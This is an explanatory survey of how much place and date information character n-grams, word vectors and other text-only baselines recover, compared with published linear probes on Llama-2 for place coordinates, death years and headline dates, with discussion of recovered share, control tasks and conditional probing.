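Two studies from 2026 scored names at several levels of detail. One of them, *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (Inoshita, 2026), used 75,345 names from a Wikipedia-based dataset, with 500 to 800 for each of 99 nationalities. The simplest classifier was a support vector machine, which adds up weights for 1- to 4-grams. At the finest level of detail, it beat five neural networks, including two pretrained on large amounts of text.

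Ming and colleagues trained their classifier, NameBERT, on most of a dataset of 1.34 million academic authors from 99 countries. They also asked GPT-5 to guess the countries of about 4,000 authors from their names alone.

| Classifier | Coarse labels | Medium labels | Fine labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| n-gram classifier (Inoshita) | 0.77 (6 continents) | 0.68 (14 regions) | 0.48 (99 nationalities) |
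| NameBERT (Ming and colleagues) | 0.81 (12 groups) | 0.79 (39 groups) | 0.70 (99 countries) |
| GPT-5 (Ming and colleagues) | 0.79 (12 groups) | 0.75 (39 groups) | 0.59 (99 countries) |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because NameBERT's test set contains many more authors from large countries, while the other two test sets are balanced or nearly balanced. Within each row, accuracy drops most at the last step, where a classifier has to separate countries that share a language. For example, a classifier can't tell from spelling alone whether "Andrey Ivanov" is Russian or Ukrainian, however much it is trained.

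Some of the errors come from the labels. Ming and colleagues took each author's country from the university or institute on the paper, so a Chinese researcher who has only published from Germany is labelled German. "Y. Wang" appears in 14 countries. They used GPT-4o to check a sample of the name and country pairs, and it rated 84% of them plausible.

Inoshita also tested a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, which gave the right nationality for up to 78% of the people, compared with 48% for the n-gram classifier. Inoshita attributes the difference to world knowledge. Part of that knowledge may be about the people themselves, since the names come from Wikipedia, which language models were almost certainly trained on. GPT-5 is a stronger model but scored only 59% on academics, most of whom are much less famous, although the noisier labels would also have lowered its score. *Who Does This Name Remind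 You of?* (2026) presents a method that relies on a language model's associative memory to predict nationality, and tests it on the dataset Inoshita used.

When Inoshita converted GPT-4.1-mini's nationality answers into 14 regions, 86% were right, compared with 68% for the n-grams. The model scored at most 75% when asked directly for a region, which misleadingly suggests that its advantage is smaller for regions than for nationalities. With the simplest prompt, it did better on nationalities (76%) than on regions (72%), which makes little sense if it knew which countries belonged to which region.

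The model chose the right region in 86% of all cases, including those where it also got the nationality right. Inoshita writes that it did so even when it got the nationality wrong, but among its wrong answers alone, 43% were in the right region. That is about the same as the 41% for XLM-RoBERTa, one of the networks trained on the names.

If names are used to predict coordinates, the distance between the confused countries matters more than the number of errors. XLM-RoBERTa often labelled Czechs as Slovaks and Moldovans as Romanians, which would shift a prediction by a few hundred kilometres. It also labelled Brazilians as Portuguese and Peruvians as Mexicans, which would shift it by thousands.

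## How much about a date can be read from digits, names and vocabulary?

A text can state a year, refer to something with a known date, or use words and names that were common only at certain times. The table gives an invented example of each kind of cue, starting with the most direct. The ranges for headlines are worked out as if the headlines came from 2010–2020, like those in Gurnee and Tegmark's dataset.

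| Cue | Invented example | Dates it allows | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written year | Senate Panel Rejects 2014 Harbor Budget | mostly 2013 or 2014 | plans and anniversaries |
| Dated event | Greek Referendum Divides an Island Village | a few weeks in summer 2015 | Greece's prime minister also proposed a referendum in autumn 2011 |
| Officeholder | Prime Minister May Reshuffles Her Cabinet | July 2016 to July 2019 | stories that look back |
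| Vocabulary | Schools Struggle to Stop Vaping | mostly 2013 or later | the word stays in use |
| Form of a name | Ermengarde of Valmont | death between about 800 and 1300 | modern royals with similar names |
| Fashion in first names | Jennifer Kowalski | mostly births since the 1930s | early bearers of the name |

A year can be a less precise cue than the name of an event. "Greek Referendum" points to a few weeks, while "2014" leaves a range of a year or more. "Greek Referendum" is a temponym, a phrase that implies a period without stating a date. *It's High Time* (Piryani, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025) uses this term and gives "Clinton's presidency" as an example. A predictor can use a temponym only if it has learned the matching date, which a text-only baseline has to learn from other strings in its training data.

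Like a borough's name, an officeholder's name can be far more informative in one dataset than in another. In a dataset of articles from the past century, "Chancellor Merkel" would narrow an article's date to a 16-year span. In headlines from 2010 to 2020, it is almost useless because Angela Merkel was in office the whole time.

### Written years

In *Text2Time*, Gunasekaran, Babrich and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers to assign *New York Times* articles to a decade, from the 1960s to the 2010s. Some of the downloaded articles included their publication date, which the researchers deleted because a classifier "could easily cheat" if it were left in.

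They then tested how much the other years in the text mattered by deleting them. Their best classifier's accuracy fell only from 82% to about 79%, and that of a naive Bayes classifier, which combines the evidence from each word separately, fell from 63% to 61%. Articles contain other clues to their decade, such as the names of politicians and athletes. The naive Bayes classifier did best on sports articles (62%), which Gunasekaran and colleagues suggest is because the players change. It did worst on science and technology (40%), though it also had far fewer of those articles to learn from.

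The best classifier was effectively a probe. Gunasekaran and colleagues call their method fine-tuning, but they trained only a small network on the output of BERT, an early language model from Google, and kept BERT's own weights fixed. The 19-point lead over naive Bayes is therefore similar to the gap between a probe and a text-only baseline. Article length may explain some of the lead, since half of the articles from the 1960s had 35 words or fewer. The researchers tried to rule this out by shortening long articles, and accuracy stayed at 80%, but the 1960s articles may still have been recognizable by how short they were.

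Predicting the exact year is harder. NeuralDater, the system introduced in *Dating Documents using Graph Convolution Networks* (Vashishth, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2019), uses grammar and the order of events as well as words. It found the right year for 64.1% of Associated Press articles from 1995–2010 and 58.9% of *New York Times* articles from 1987–1996. A simpler classifier that used only the words and time expressions in the text reached 57.5% and 50.5%.

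Vashishth and colleagues also compared Associated Press articles that mentioned a year with those that didn't. NeuralDater did worse on articles without a year but beat the older methods on both groups. Two older methods dated a 1999 article too early because it mentions 1995, before describing something that happened "four years after". NeuralDater dated this article correctly but still made mistakes when an article contained several misleading years.

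Many of these errors arise because an article can be about earlier events. Piryani and colleagues distinguish the publication date from the "focus time", the period that a text is mainly about. An article from 2013 about the 2010 Academy Awards has a focus time of 2010. The classifier in *Text2Time* assigned the 1980s to a 1990s article about Soviet troops and to a 2010s writer's memories of the 1988 baseball season. Gurnee and Tegmark's headline probes also predict the publication date, so they can make the same error, especially with obituaries.

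### Dates from ordinary words

In *Dating Texts without Explicit Temporal Cues*, Kumar, Lease and colleagues (2012) removed dates, numbers and very common words from Wikipedia biographies before training models to predict the midpoint of each person's life from the remaining text. Their data covered 3800 BC to AD 2010.

They divided the timeline into slices of ten years. For each slice, they joined together all the training biographies of people who were alive at the time, and counted the words. Abraham Lincoln's biography, for example, went into every slice from his birth in 1809 to his death in 1865. They then estimated the probability of a word w in a slice as

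P(w | slice) = λ × (share of w in the slice) + (1 − λ) × (share of w in all slices).

The second term keeps a word's probability above zero when the word is missing from a slice. To date a new biography, the best method calculated a score for each slice by multiplying together the probabilities of all the biography's words and the slice's share of the training biographies. It then predicted the middle of the slice with the highest product.

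Kumar and colleagues report a median error of 22 years and a mean error of 36 on the data they used to tune the method, and 22.5 and 37.4 years on the test set. These errors are less impressive than they look against a range of almost 6,000 years, because most people with a Wikipedia biography lived recently. Guessing 1915 for everyone gives a median error of 38.5 years and a mean of 81.1.

In a second test, Kumar and colleagues spread the dates evenly by using Wikipedia's pages on the events of single years, from 500 BC to AD 2010. With word counts learned from the biographies, the median error was 20 years and the mean error was 37.9 years, compared with a mean error of 627 years for always guessing the middle of the range. Even if the root-mean-square error were four times the mean error, R² would be about 0.96. A high R² over a long range of dates therefore doesn't require a language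 model, at least when the text is longer than a name.

The third test used English short stories from 1798–2008, which mention few historical people. The median error was 19 years and the mean 22.9, so ordinary vocabulary also contains some information about the date. But these stories average about 14,000 words.

For each word, Kumar and colleagues averaged the prediction errors of the biographies that contained it, to see which words helped most. The words with the smallest errors were mostly uncommon nouns, especially rare surnames and titles, such as "Capote" and "Cranmer". Some were names for new things, such as "teleplay". Common words such as "goodness" and "lantern" had some of the largest errors.

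### Recent results

Repushko and Chepel (2026) dated much shorter texts in *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?*, using Greek papyri from the 4th century BC to the 9th century AD, mostly everyday documents. They removed everything except the letters and trained several models to predict the year. The best model used letter n-grams and had a mean error of 55 years, compared with 184 for always guessing the median date. It put 68% of the papyri in the right century, compared with 29% for always guessing the most common century.

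A ridge regression on letter n-grams, the same kind of predictor as Garg's simplest baseline, had a mean error of 83 years and predicted the right century for 41% of the papyri. Some of the papyri contain dating formulas, so these scores don't come only from spelling and vocabulary. The dates are partly editors' judgements, which often follow century boundaries, and a model can learn those habits.

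Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, trained a language model, DeBERTa-v3, to date short English passages so that they could check whether chatbots imitating writers of the past sound right for the period. For example, a medical textbook from 1888 calls a contraction of the heart the "real cause" of blood flow, while a modern chatbot calls it the "primary driver". All these words existed in 1888, but the phrase "primary driver" was rare before 1960.

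The model was trained on 66,000 passages from the 1700s to the 2020s, with each author's work on only one side of the split. It gives a probability for each decade. Underwood and colleagues scored it by comparing all these probabilities with the true date, using a measure that equals the ordinary error in years if the model is certain of one date. The average score for passages from 1831–1930 was 16.7 years.

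That is a modest result. Giving every year from 1700 to 2030 the same probability would score about 31 years on these passages. Doing the same for only 1831–1930 would score 16.7 years, so the model did about as well as someone who knew only that the passage came from that century. Longer passages allowed more precise predictions.

Some words give only an earliest date. *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*, a 2025 paper on models trained on texts from different periods, lists word senses with the year each first appeared. For example, "dead" used of a phone dates from 1882. A sentence that uses the word this way must be from 1882 or later, but the word doesn't help distinguish 1900 from 2000.

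Spelling also changes over time. *BIRD* (2025) tests models on inscriptions from ancient Chinese bronzes, in which the same character can have several written forms. Treating these forms as equivalent helped the models restore missing text. Emphasising the differences worked better for dating, raising the average score from 66.5 to 68.9. Lists of historical figures usually lose this evidence because they give names in a standard modern spelling. For example, Blanche of Castile appears under her modern English name, regardless of how scribes wrote it in the 13th century.

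### Why one word can decide the date of a headline

Deleting the years from a full article removes little of the evidence of its date, but a headline contains much less evidence to begin with. The example headline about pilgrims in Mecca has 11 words.

In Kumar and colleagues' method, one distinctive word can outweigh several words that weakly favour another period. Suppose there are two periods, early and late, with equal numbers of training texts. An eight-word headline contains one word that is 50 times as common in the late period, such as the name of a new president. Each of the other seven words is 3% more common in the early period. Together, those seven favour the early period by a factor of only 1.03⁷, or about 1.23, so the odds are about 41 to 1 for the late period.

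Now suppose an article contains the same name and 200 other words that are each 3% more common in the early period. Together, those words favour the early period by a factor of 1.03²⁰⁰, or about 370. Dividing this by the name's factor of 50 gives odds of about 7 to 1 for the early period. A ridge regression adds weights instead of multiplying probabilities, but a single informative n-gram similarly has more influence when there are few others.

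Repushko and Chepel give a related calculation for papyri. A 500-letter text with a fifth of its letters wrong still has about 250 intact 3-grams, while a perfect 50-letter text has only about 50. Their best model had a mean error of 80 years on texts with fewer than 100 letters, compared with 55 years overall.

Personal names are even shorter. "Carl Sagan" has ten characters, including the space, and 24 n-grams of two to four characters, while the headline about Mecca has 207 such n-grams. Ithaca, a system that restores and dates Greek inscriptions, doesn't accept texts of fewer than 50 characters, according to *Apollo Restore* (2026).

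A single misleading word can badly skew the date estimated for a short text. Kumar and colleagues found "time warps" among the shortest of Wikipedia's year pages. Their method put several years from around AD 150–250 in the second century BC. These pages had only 40 to 50 words, including "Roman", "Han" and "Dynasty". These words made up a larger share of the biographies from the second century BC, which were all about Greek, Roman and Chinese figures.

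Many headlines contain no strong marker of their date, so a text-only predictor's score depends heavily on how many contain one. Garg's n-gram baseline reaches an R² of 0.45 on the headlines. Deleting the years could lower that by much more than the two or three percentage points lost in *Text2Time*.

### What a personal name reveals about the year of death

A regnal number is weak evidence of a date without the rest of the name. Pope John XVIII died in 1009 and Louis XVIII of France in 1824, but an n-gram regression gives the character sequences within "XVIII", such as "XVII" and "VIII", the same weights in both names, so it can't learn one rule for popes and another for French kings.

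Territorial names are ambiguous too, because royal families kept using them after the early modern period. Margaret of Denmark, a queen of Scotland, died in 1486, and Alexandra of Denmark, a queen of the United Kingdom, died in 1925. A predictor that dates both near the average for such names would be centuries off for at least one.

Other customs set rough limits on the date:

- Male Roman citizens often had three names, as in Marcus Tullius Cicero, from the last centuries BC until about the third century AD.
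- In England, surnames became hereditary between roughly the 12th and 15th centuries.
- Turkey made surnames compulsory in 1934, so a person listed with a modern Turkish surname probably lived at least until then.

Even the name "Carl Sagan", which has no number or territory, gives some information about when the person lived. A European with a first name and an inherited surname is unlikely to have died before about 1200. The same reasoning fails for Chinese names, because Chinese surnames are much older. Zhang Qian was an envoy of the Han dynasty in the second century BC, but his name would look normal today.

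The language of a name can also hint at a date, because the mix of regions in the dataset changes from period to period. If most of the ancient figures are Greek, Roman or Chinese, an ending such as "-us" or "-os" suggests antiquity. Such endings can mislead, since Copernicus died in 1543 and the Greek president Konstantinos Karamanlis in 1998.

First names can indicate a date more precisely, but only over short periods. The US Social Security Administration publishes counts of first names by year of birth since 1880. Jennifer was the most common name for newborn girls from 1970 to 1984, so a researcher can make a fair guess at the age of an American Jennifer. These counts cover one country and about 5% of the 3,000 years in the historical figures dataset. They also give the year of birth, while the probes predict the year of death.

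Names are often little help in dating texts from earlier periods because they stay in use for so long. *Re-Examining the Statistical Methodology and Onomastic Claims of Gregor and Blais' Argument*, a 2025 paper in a dispute about names in ancient texts, criticises a list of names that was supposed to cover only 4 BC to AD 73. The people it says don't belong on the list include Judah ben Tabbaa, who was active around 80 BC, and Joseph ben Yoezer, who lived earlier still. Nobody could have spotted these mistakes from the names Judah and Joseph, because both were in use before and during the period. Names can also come back into fashion, as Alfred did in the 19th century, a thousand years after Alfred the Great.

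Kumar and colleagues' finding about rare surnames supports the idea that names indicate a period, but it comes from whole biographies. A biography also mentions relatives, rivals and rulers from the same time, whereas the historical figures dataset gives only each person's own name.

However, even a rough hint about when someone died improves predictions a lot on this dataset, because about a fifth of the figures died by 1150 and their deaths are spread over some 2,000 years. Splitting the figures into those who died before and after 1150, and predicting the average death year for each group, would give an R² of roughly 0.6 to 0.7, depending on how the early deaths are distributed. Garg's n-gram baseline reaches 0.60, about what a predictor could achieve by distinguishing ancient and early medieval names from later ones.

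## How much of the published scores do character n-grams reproduce?

Garg fitted predictors to the character n-grams of every string in Gurnee and Tegmark's six datasets and scored them on the same held-out items as the published Llama-2 probes. The n-gram predictors reached an R² of 0.61 for world places and 0.16 for songs, films and books, with the other four datasets in between. The probes did better on five of the six datasets, often by a wide margin. On New York City places, the n-gram predictors beat the probe on the smallest model and came close to the probe on the largest.

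### How Garg built the baseline

A baseline is comparable with a probe only if both use the same strings, answers and split. Garg therefore used the model's input strings and kept the released training and test split. As a check, Garg also refitted one published probe, the one for New York on the smallest Llama-2 model, and got an R² of 0.218, compared with the published 0.219. The other probe scores in the comparison come from Gurnee and Tegmark's paper and are for linear probes on a layer 60% of the way through each model.

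The table of 2-, 3- and 4-gram counts can have a very large number of columns. The 26 letters alone allow 676 pairs, 17,576 triples and 456,976 four-letter sequences, although most of the longer sequences never occur in a name.

Garg tried four predictors on these counts:

- a ridge regression, which adds up a weight for each n-gram
- two versions of gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up hundreds of decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier trees left
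- a small neural network with two hidden layers

Trees and networks can also learn how n-grams combine. With enough examples, a tree could learn to rely on the "ac" in Trélissac more than the "tre", instead of adding their weights and predicting a location in the sea.

Only the ridge regression uses the full table. For the other three predictors, Garg compressed it to 1,024 columns with a truncated singular value decomposition, which finds the weighted combinations of columns that preserve the most variation in the counts. Such compression tends to lose information about rare n-grams, so these three predictors may miss a clue that appears in only a few names.

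To choose a predictor for each dataset, Garg compared the four candidates on held-out training items and scored only the winner on the test items. Choosing by test score would have made the baseline look stronger than it is, because part of the winner's lead would be luck.

Garg also gives a 95% confidence interval for each baseline score, calculated by drawing 1,000 new test sets at random from the original one, with repeats allowed, and recalculating R² each time. For New York, Garg drew whole complexes instead of single buildings. For songs, films and books, Garg drew all of a creator's works together. The terminals of one airport have almost the same coordinates, so treating them as independent evidence would make the interval too narrow.

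### Floor, ceiling and recovered share

Garg calls the baseline's score the floor. The formal definition uses three quantities: T is the coordinate or date to predict, O is the description of the string that the baseline uses, and I is the full input that the model receives. Var(T) is the variance of the answers, and E[Var(T | O)] is the average variance that remains among items with the same description. Then

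floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

headroom = ceiling − floor.

The floor is the highest R² that any predictor could reach from O, and the ceiling is the highest that any predictor could reach from I. If a probe on the model's activations has a held-out score of R²_H, its recovered share is

U_H = (R²_H − floor) / headroom.

The share is 0 for a probe that matches the baseline, 1 for a probe that does as well as the input allows, and negative for a probe that does worse than the baseline.

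Taken literally, these definitions would leave no headroom for names. The n-grams of "Fenway Park" identify the string almost perfectly, so a predictor that had memorised an atlas could use them to return the stadium's exact coordinates. Garg acknowledges this and in practice sets the floor at the score a predictor can reach after learning only from the probe's training items. If Fenway Park is in the test set, the baseline has never seen its location and has to guess from pieces of the name. The headroom is then what the language model can add to that score, through knowledge from its own training or computation on the string.

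Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, illustrate the same distinction with an encrypted document. It contains as much information about its topic as the plain text does, but a reader without the key can't use that information.

The ceiling is harder to estimate, because predicting where a place is from its name takes knowledge that the training items can't supply. Garg therefore set it to 1, the highest possible value. For world places and the smallest Llama-2 model, this gives

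U_H = (0.881 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) = 0.271 / 0.39 ≈ 0.69.

Garg reports 0.70, presumably from a floor with more decimal places.

With a ceiling of 1, the recovered share is the fraction of the n-gram baseline's squared error that the probe removes. The n-grams leave 39% of the variance in coordinates unexplained and the probe leaves 12%, so the probe's total squared error is about 30% of the baseline's and the recovered share is about 70%. The improvement is smaller in degrees or kilometres, because R² is based on squared errors. The square root of 0.30 is about 0.55, so the probe's typical error is a little over half the baseline's.

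### The scores for all six datasets

The table combines Garg's floors and recovered shares with the published scores of the linear probes on Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-70B, the smallest and largest models. It also gives the floor as a percentage of each probe's score.

| Dataset | Floor (95% interval) | Probe R² (7B / 70B) | Floor as % of probe R² (7B / 70B) | U_H (7B / 70B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.881 / 0.911 | 69 / 67 | 0.70 / 0.77 |
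| US places | 0.46 (0.44–0.48) | 0.799 / 0.864 | 58 / 53 | 0.63 / 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 (0.29–0.37) | 0.219 / 0.359 | 151 / 92 | −0.17 / 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 (0.59–0.62) | 0.785 / 0.835 | 76 / 72 | 0.46 / 0.58 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 (0.05–0.28) | 0.788 / 0.885 | 20 / 18 | 0.75 / 0.86 |
| News headlines | 0.45 (0.43–0.47) | 0.564 / 0.746 | 80 / 60 | 0.21 / 0.54 |

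For world places and the 7B model, character n-grams reproduce 69% of the probe's published score, so that much was available without a language model. The probe recovers 70% of the headroom, meaning that it removes 70% of the error left by the n-gram baseline. The two figures are compatible because the first is a share of the probe's score and the second is a share of the baseline's error.

The same ratio of baseline to probe score can correspond to very different reductions in error. Suppose the character n-gram baseline scores 0.90 on one dataset and the probe scores 0.99, while on another dataset they score 0.30 and 0.33. The baseline reaches 91% of the probe's score on both, but the probe removes 90% of the baseline's error on the first dataset and only 4% on the second.

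The recovered share exaggerates small differences when the floor is close to the ceiling, because it divides them by a tiny headroom. One of Garg's probes for predicting a user's education from a conversation had an accuracy of 0.93 against a floor of 0.97, which gives a share of −1.17. The smallest headroom in the table is 0.39, so the shares for places and dates don't have this problem.

With the 7B model, the probes improve on character n-grams far more for songs, films and books than for historical figures. The n-grams score only 0.16 for the works but 0.60 for the figures. Comparing the raw probe scores alone would be misleading, because they are nearly the same, at 0.788 for the works and 0.785 for the figures.

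### Places around the world and in the United States

The n-grams score highest on world places, where the probes still recover 70% to 77% of the variance the n-grams leave unexplained. The n-grams score lower on US places, where the probes recover 63% and 75% of the unexplained variance. Garg concludes that most of this variance in the two datasets reflects information beyond the names.

Barenholtz built a separate baseline for world places from static word embeddings, which are based on which words appear together in ordinary text rather than on spelling. Its R² was 0.50 to 0.59, a little below Garg's floor.

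The lower floor for the United States is consistent with the spelling of its place names. Spelling can help distinguish places in Poland from places in Japan, but it is much less useful for distinguishing Ohio from Oregon, where settlers used many of the same English names. About a quarter of the world names also include a state or province, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark handled shared county and city names in the US dataset by deleting places. ZIP codes, however, should raise the US floor. Garg reports one floor per dataset and doesn't measure how much each of these clues contributes.

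Knowing each place's country is enough to reach a recovered share of 0.70 for world places, without detailed knowledge of where each town is. Barenholtz's country-average predictor, which uses only the true country of each place, reaches an R² of about 0.965. Its recovered share would be (0.965 − 0.61) / 0.39, or about 0.91, which is higher than that of either probe. The 0.70 share is still good evidence that the activations contain information the n-gram baseline couldn't learn, but that information could be mostly which country each place is in.

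### New York City

For New York, character n-grams score 0.33. The probes on Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B score 0.219 and 0.237, both below the confidence interval for the n-gram score. The probe on Llama-2-70B scores 0.359, which is higher than the n-gram score but still within its confidence interval.

A probe can score below the floor set by character n-grams. A score at or below that floor is no evidence of anything beyond the text. The n-gram table contains every run of letters in the name, but the probe has only the vector at the last token. The model may not have kept the number of a school or the word "Brooklyn" in that vector in a form that a weighted sum can use.

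Gurnee and Tegmark expected low scores on the New York dataset because most of its places are obscure. They also noticed that the largest model's lead over the smaller ones was greatest there, and suggested that large enough models could eventually form detailed maps of individual cities. Garg points out that a larger model could produce the same pattern by making better use of borough names and numbers. The scores don't show which explanation is right, since the n-grams alone do almost as well as the 70B model.

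One of Gurnee and Tegmark's own checks supports the same conclusion. They measured each prediction's proximity error, which is the proportion of places whose predicted positions are closer to the true location than the place's own prediction is. Random predictions have an error of 0.5. For the 70B model, the average error was 0.262 when the probe's training data included places from the same borough, and 0.433 when it excluded the whole borough. Most of the probe's advantage over chance therefore depended on training data from the same borough.

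The comparison with the 70B model is less certain than the one with the 7B model. The interval of 0.29 to 0.37 covers only the baseline's score, and the probe's 0.359 would also change somewhat with a different set of test places. Depending on where the baseline's true score falls in that interval, the 70B probe's recovered share is between about −0.02 and 0.10. A more precise test would resample the same places for both predictors and compute the difference between their scores, but this requires the 70B probe's individual predictions.

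Even if the n-grams clearly outscored the activations, that would not show whether Llama-2 represents any of New York's layout. The activations might lack some of the clues in the n-grams but contain other information that the n-grams don't.

### Historical figures

The n-grams reach an R² of 0.60 for the year of death, leaving 40% of the variance unexplained. The 7B probe removes 46% of the n-grams' squared error, the 13B probe (R² 0.804) removes 51%, and the 70B probe removes 58%. Barenholtz's static word embeddings reach 0.42 to 0.57 for the same people, again a little below the n-grams.

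The floor is about as high as the one for world places, but the probes exceed it by less. One possible reason is that some of the people are obscure. Gurnee and Tegmark kept up to 350 people per decade over nearly 3,000 years, and for many decades that must include people who rarely appear in the text a language model is trained on. If a model has learned little about a person, its activations can contain little information beyond the form of the name.

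### Songs, films and books

This dataset has by far the lowest floor and the highest recovered shares. Its floor also has the widest confidence interval, from 0.05 to 0.28, but this uncertainty has little effect on the recovered shares because the probes score far above the whole interval. Garg calculates that across that interval, the recovered share stays between 0.71 and 0.78 for the 7B model and between 0.85 and 0.88 for the 70B model.

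Garg tentatively attributes the low score of the n-gram baseline to the split by creator, which stops the baseline from dating one Stephen King novel by another. The narrow range of dates, 1950 to 2020, may also matter. Song titles from 1965 and 2005 share most of their vocabulary, so the text besides the creator's name wouldn't help the baseline much either. Refitting the baseline with a random split would show how much of the low score comes from splitting by creator.

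The probes still scored 0.79 to 0.89 on the same split. A language model's training text covers creators who are missing from the probe's training data, so the model can contain information about when they worked that the n-gram baseline lacks.

### News headlines

For headlines, the recovered share rises with model size, from 0.21 for the 7B model to about 0.35 for the 13B model (which scores 0.645) and 0.54 for the 70B model. The floor is the same for all three because it doesn't involve a language model.

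If the headlines were spread evenly over 2010–2020, always guessing the middle would give a typical (root-mean-square) error of 3.2 years. The n-grams, with an R² of 0.45, would reduce that to about 2.4 years, the 7B probe to 2.1 and the 70B probe to 1.6. The 7B model is the smallest, and its probe's error would be about three months less than that of the n-grams.

The published scores may understate what the models' activations contain about headlines. They come from the vector at the headline's last token, which in the headline about Mecca is part of the word "Hajj". Gurnee and Tegmark found that adding a full stop to the headline and probing there gave notably better results. They suggest that models store a summary of the sentence in the vector at a full stop. Adding a full stop could not help the n-gram baseline much, because every headline would have the same extra character.

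### How the choice of ceiling and baseline affects the result

Even a perfect reader could not work out the answer from some strings, although setting the ceiling to 1 assumes they always could. A name such as "City Hall" fits many buildings, and a headline about a budget vote might come from any of several years. If the best possible R² on the headlines were 0.80, the recovered shares would be 0.33 for the 7B model and 0.85 for the 70B model, instead of Garg's 0.21 and 0.54. Garg's ceiling of 1 can therefore make a positive share too low, but not too high.

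The floor can also be too low. Garg tried only one description of the strings and four predictors, and a better text-only baseline would reduce every recovered share. It might use longer n-grams, mark the beginning and end of each word, or count whole words. More training items would also improve the baseline, since it learns only from those. Raising every floor by 0.05 would lower the 7B model's share from 0.70 to 0.65 for world places, but from 0.21 to 0.13 for headlines. The result for world places is therefore much less sensitive to the baseline.

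These two errors push the share in opposite directions, so Garg treats the values as approximate. Where a probe scores close to the floor, as in New York, Garg recommends comparing the raw scores, which doesn't involve a ceiling.

The comparison also isn't perfectly even, because the baseline could use trees or a neural network, while the published probes in the table are linear. If a nonlinear predictor scored best on a dataset, part of that dataset's floor comes from combinations of n-grams that a linear predictor would have missed. Garg names the best predictor for the paper's other studies but not for these six datasets. The linear predictor scored best in every comparison in the study of user attributes, and trees raised the floor from 0.76 to 0.80 in a study of the board game Othello, so nonlinear predictors may add little here too.

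Gurnee and Tegmark's nonlinear probes allow a rough check. They score slightly higher than the linear probes on world places, which would raise the 7B model's share from 0.70 to about 0.74. They score lower on New York, where even the 70B model's 0.312 is below the n-grams' 0.33. The largest change is on headlines, where the nonlinear probe on the 7B model scores only 0.467, just above the floor of 0.45. The nonlinear probe probably failed here, since the linear probe scored 0.564 from the same activations.

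Garg tested the estimation procedure on two simulated problems where the exact floor and ceiling are known, one about combining medical-style studies and one about gene activity. The estimates were close to the exact values. In the gene simulation, for example, the estimated ceiling was 0.87 and the exact one was 0.88. This supports the fitting procedure, but it can't show whether n-gram counts describe a name well enough.

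### How control tasks differ from a text-only baseline

Researchers were looking for ways to put probe scores into context long before Garg's comparison. One well-known method addresses the risk that a probe memorises the answers. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) worked with probes that predict the part of speech of each word in a sentence. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels at random, so "run" might get label 12 and keep it wherever it occurs. The labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can only learn them by identifying each word and memorising its label.

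A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task with random labels. On the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe reached 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A neural network with one hidden layer reached 97.3% on parts of speech, but also 92.8% on the random labels. Its selectivity was only 4.5 points, so its high score on parts of speech is weaker evidence about ELMo.

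A probe can be highly selective even if it succeeds because of spelling. The ending "-grad" is associated with Slavic countries, so it helps a probe predict true coordinates but not random labels. Control tasks measure the probe's capacity to memorise, so a text-only baseline is needed to measure how much can be predicted from the input text alone.

Control tasks also depend on words from training recurring in the test data. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) notes that a lookup table with no trained weights could solve them by returning the label a word had in training, or the most common label if the word is new. In the place and date datasets, the test names are new. If a researcher gave every name random coordinates, no probe could predict them for the test names, so the control score would be about zero however much the probe could memorise.

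### What conditional probing would add

Garg's recovered share starts from a subtraction, the probe's score minus the baseline's. Hewitt and colleagues show how this can undervalue a model's activations. They imagine activations that contain the part of speech only for words used unusually, such as a noun used as a verb. Because unusual uses are rare, a baseline that knows each word's most common part of speech would score much higher overall than a probe on these activations. The subtraction would be negative, even though the activations contain information the baseline lacks.

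Their alternative, conditional probing, gives the baseline's information to both predictors. One is trained on the baseline alone and the other on the baseline and the activations together. The difference between their scores measures what the activations add. For a coordinate or a date, Garg shows that this comes to

gain = R² (n-grams and activations together) − R² (n-grams alone).

Subtracting a baseline's score can lead to a different conclusion than conditional probing. Hewitt and colleagues compared two layers of ELMo with the word vectors that the model starts from. By subtraction, the first layer added 0.20 bits of usable information about parts of speech and the second added 0.16. By conditional probing, they added 0.22 and 0.20 bits, so the gap between the layers was half as large. The second layer had lost some of the information in the word vectors, and subtraction deducted that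 loss from what the layer had added.

The same could happen with New York if the n-grams place schools well because many names include a borough, while Llama-2's activations place landmarks well because its training text describes them. The two predictors could then have similar scores while succeeding on different places. Together they would score much higher than either does alone, even though the simple subtraction is close to zero or negative.

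With ideal predictors and unlimited data, the gain from conditional probing is at least the simple difference between the two scores, because a predictor given both the n-grams and the activations can always ignore the n-grams. For headlines and the 7B model, that minimum is 0.564 − 0.45, or about 0.11. The true gain could be several times larger if the n-grams and the activations explain different parts of the variance.

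Garg tried both methods on Othello-GPT, a model trained on sequences of moves in Othello, where placing a disc can flip the opponent's discs to the other colour. The baseline used who had placed each disc and ignored all flips. It predicted whether a square was black, white or empty with 76.8% accuracy, while a linear probe on the activations reached 74.5%. Combining the baseline with the activations gave 76.7%, so the activations added nothing that a linear probe could use. When the labels were instead "mine", "theirs" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move, adding the activations raised the accuracy from 80.8% to 98.9%. Simple subtraction led to the same conclusions for both sets of labels.

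Garg didn't apply conditional probing to the place and date datasets. Doing so for the 7B model would be fairly easy, since a researcher would only need to join the table of n-gram counts to the table of activations and refit the regression. A gain near zero for New York would mean that the activations add nothing a linear probe can use beyond the n-grams. If the gain were clear, the model would have some knowledge of the city that the low published score doesn't reflect.

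## How much does a bag of tokens reproduce?

The vectors a language model assigns to tokens before any processing are enough to roughly predict place and time. Barenholtz averaged these vectors over all the tokens in each name, which discards their order, and fitted a ridge regression to the averages. The regression explained 52% to 60% of the variance in the coordinates of world places and 52% of the variance in historical figures' years of death. Earlier versions of the paper used small sets of cities, but the current one uses Gurnee and Tegmark's released data and their training and test split.

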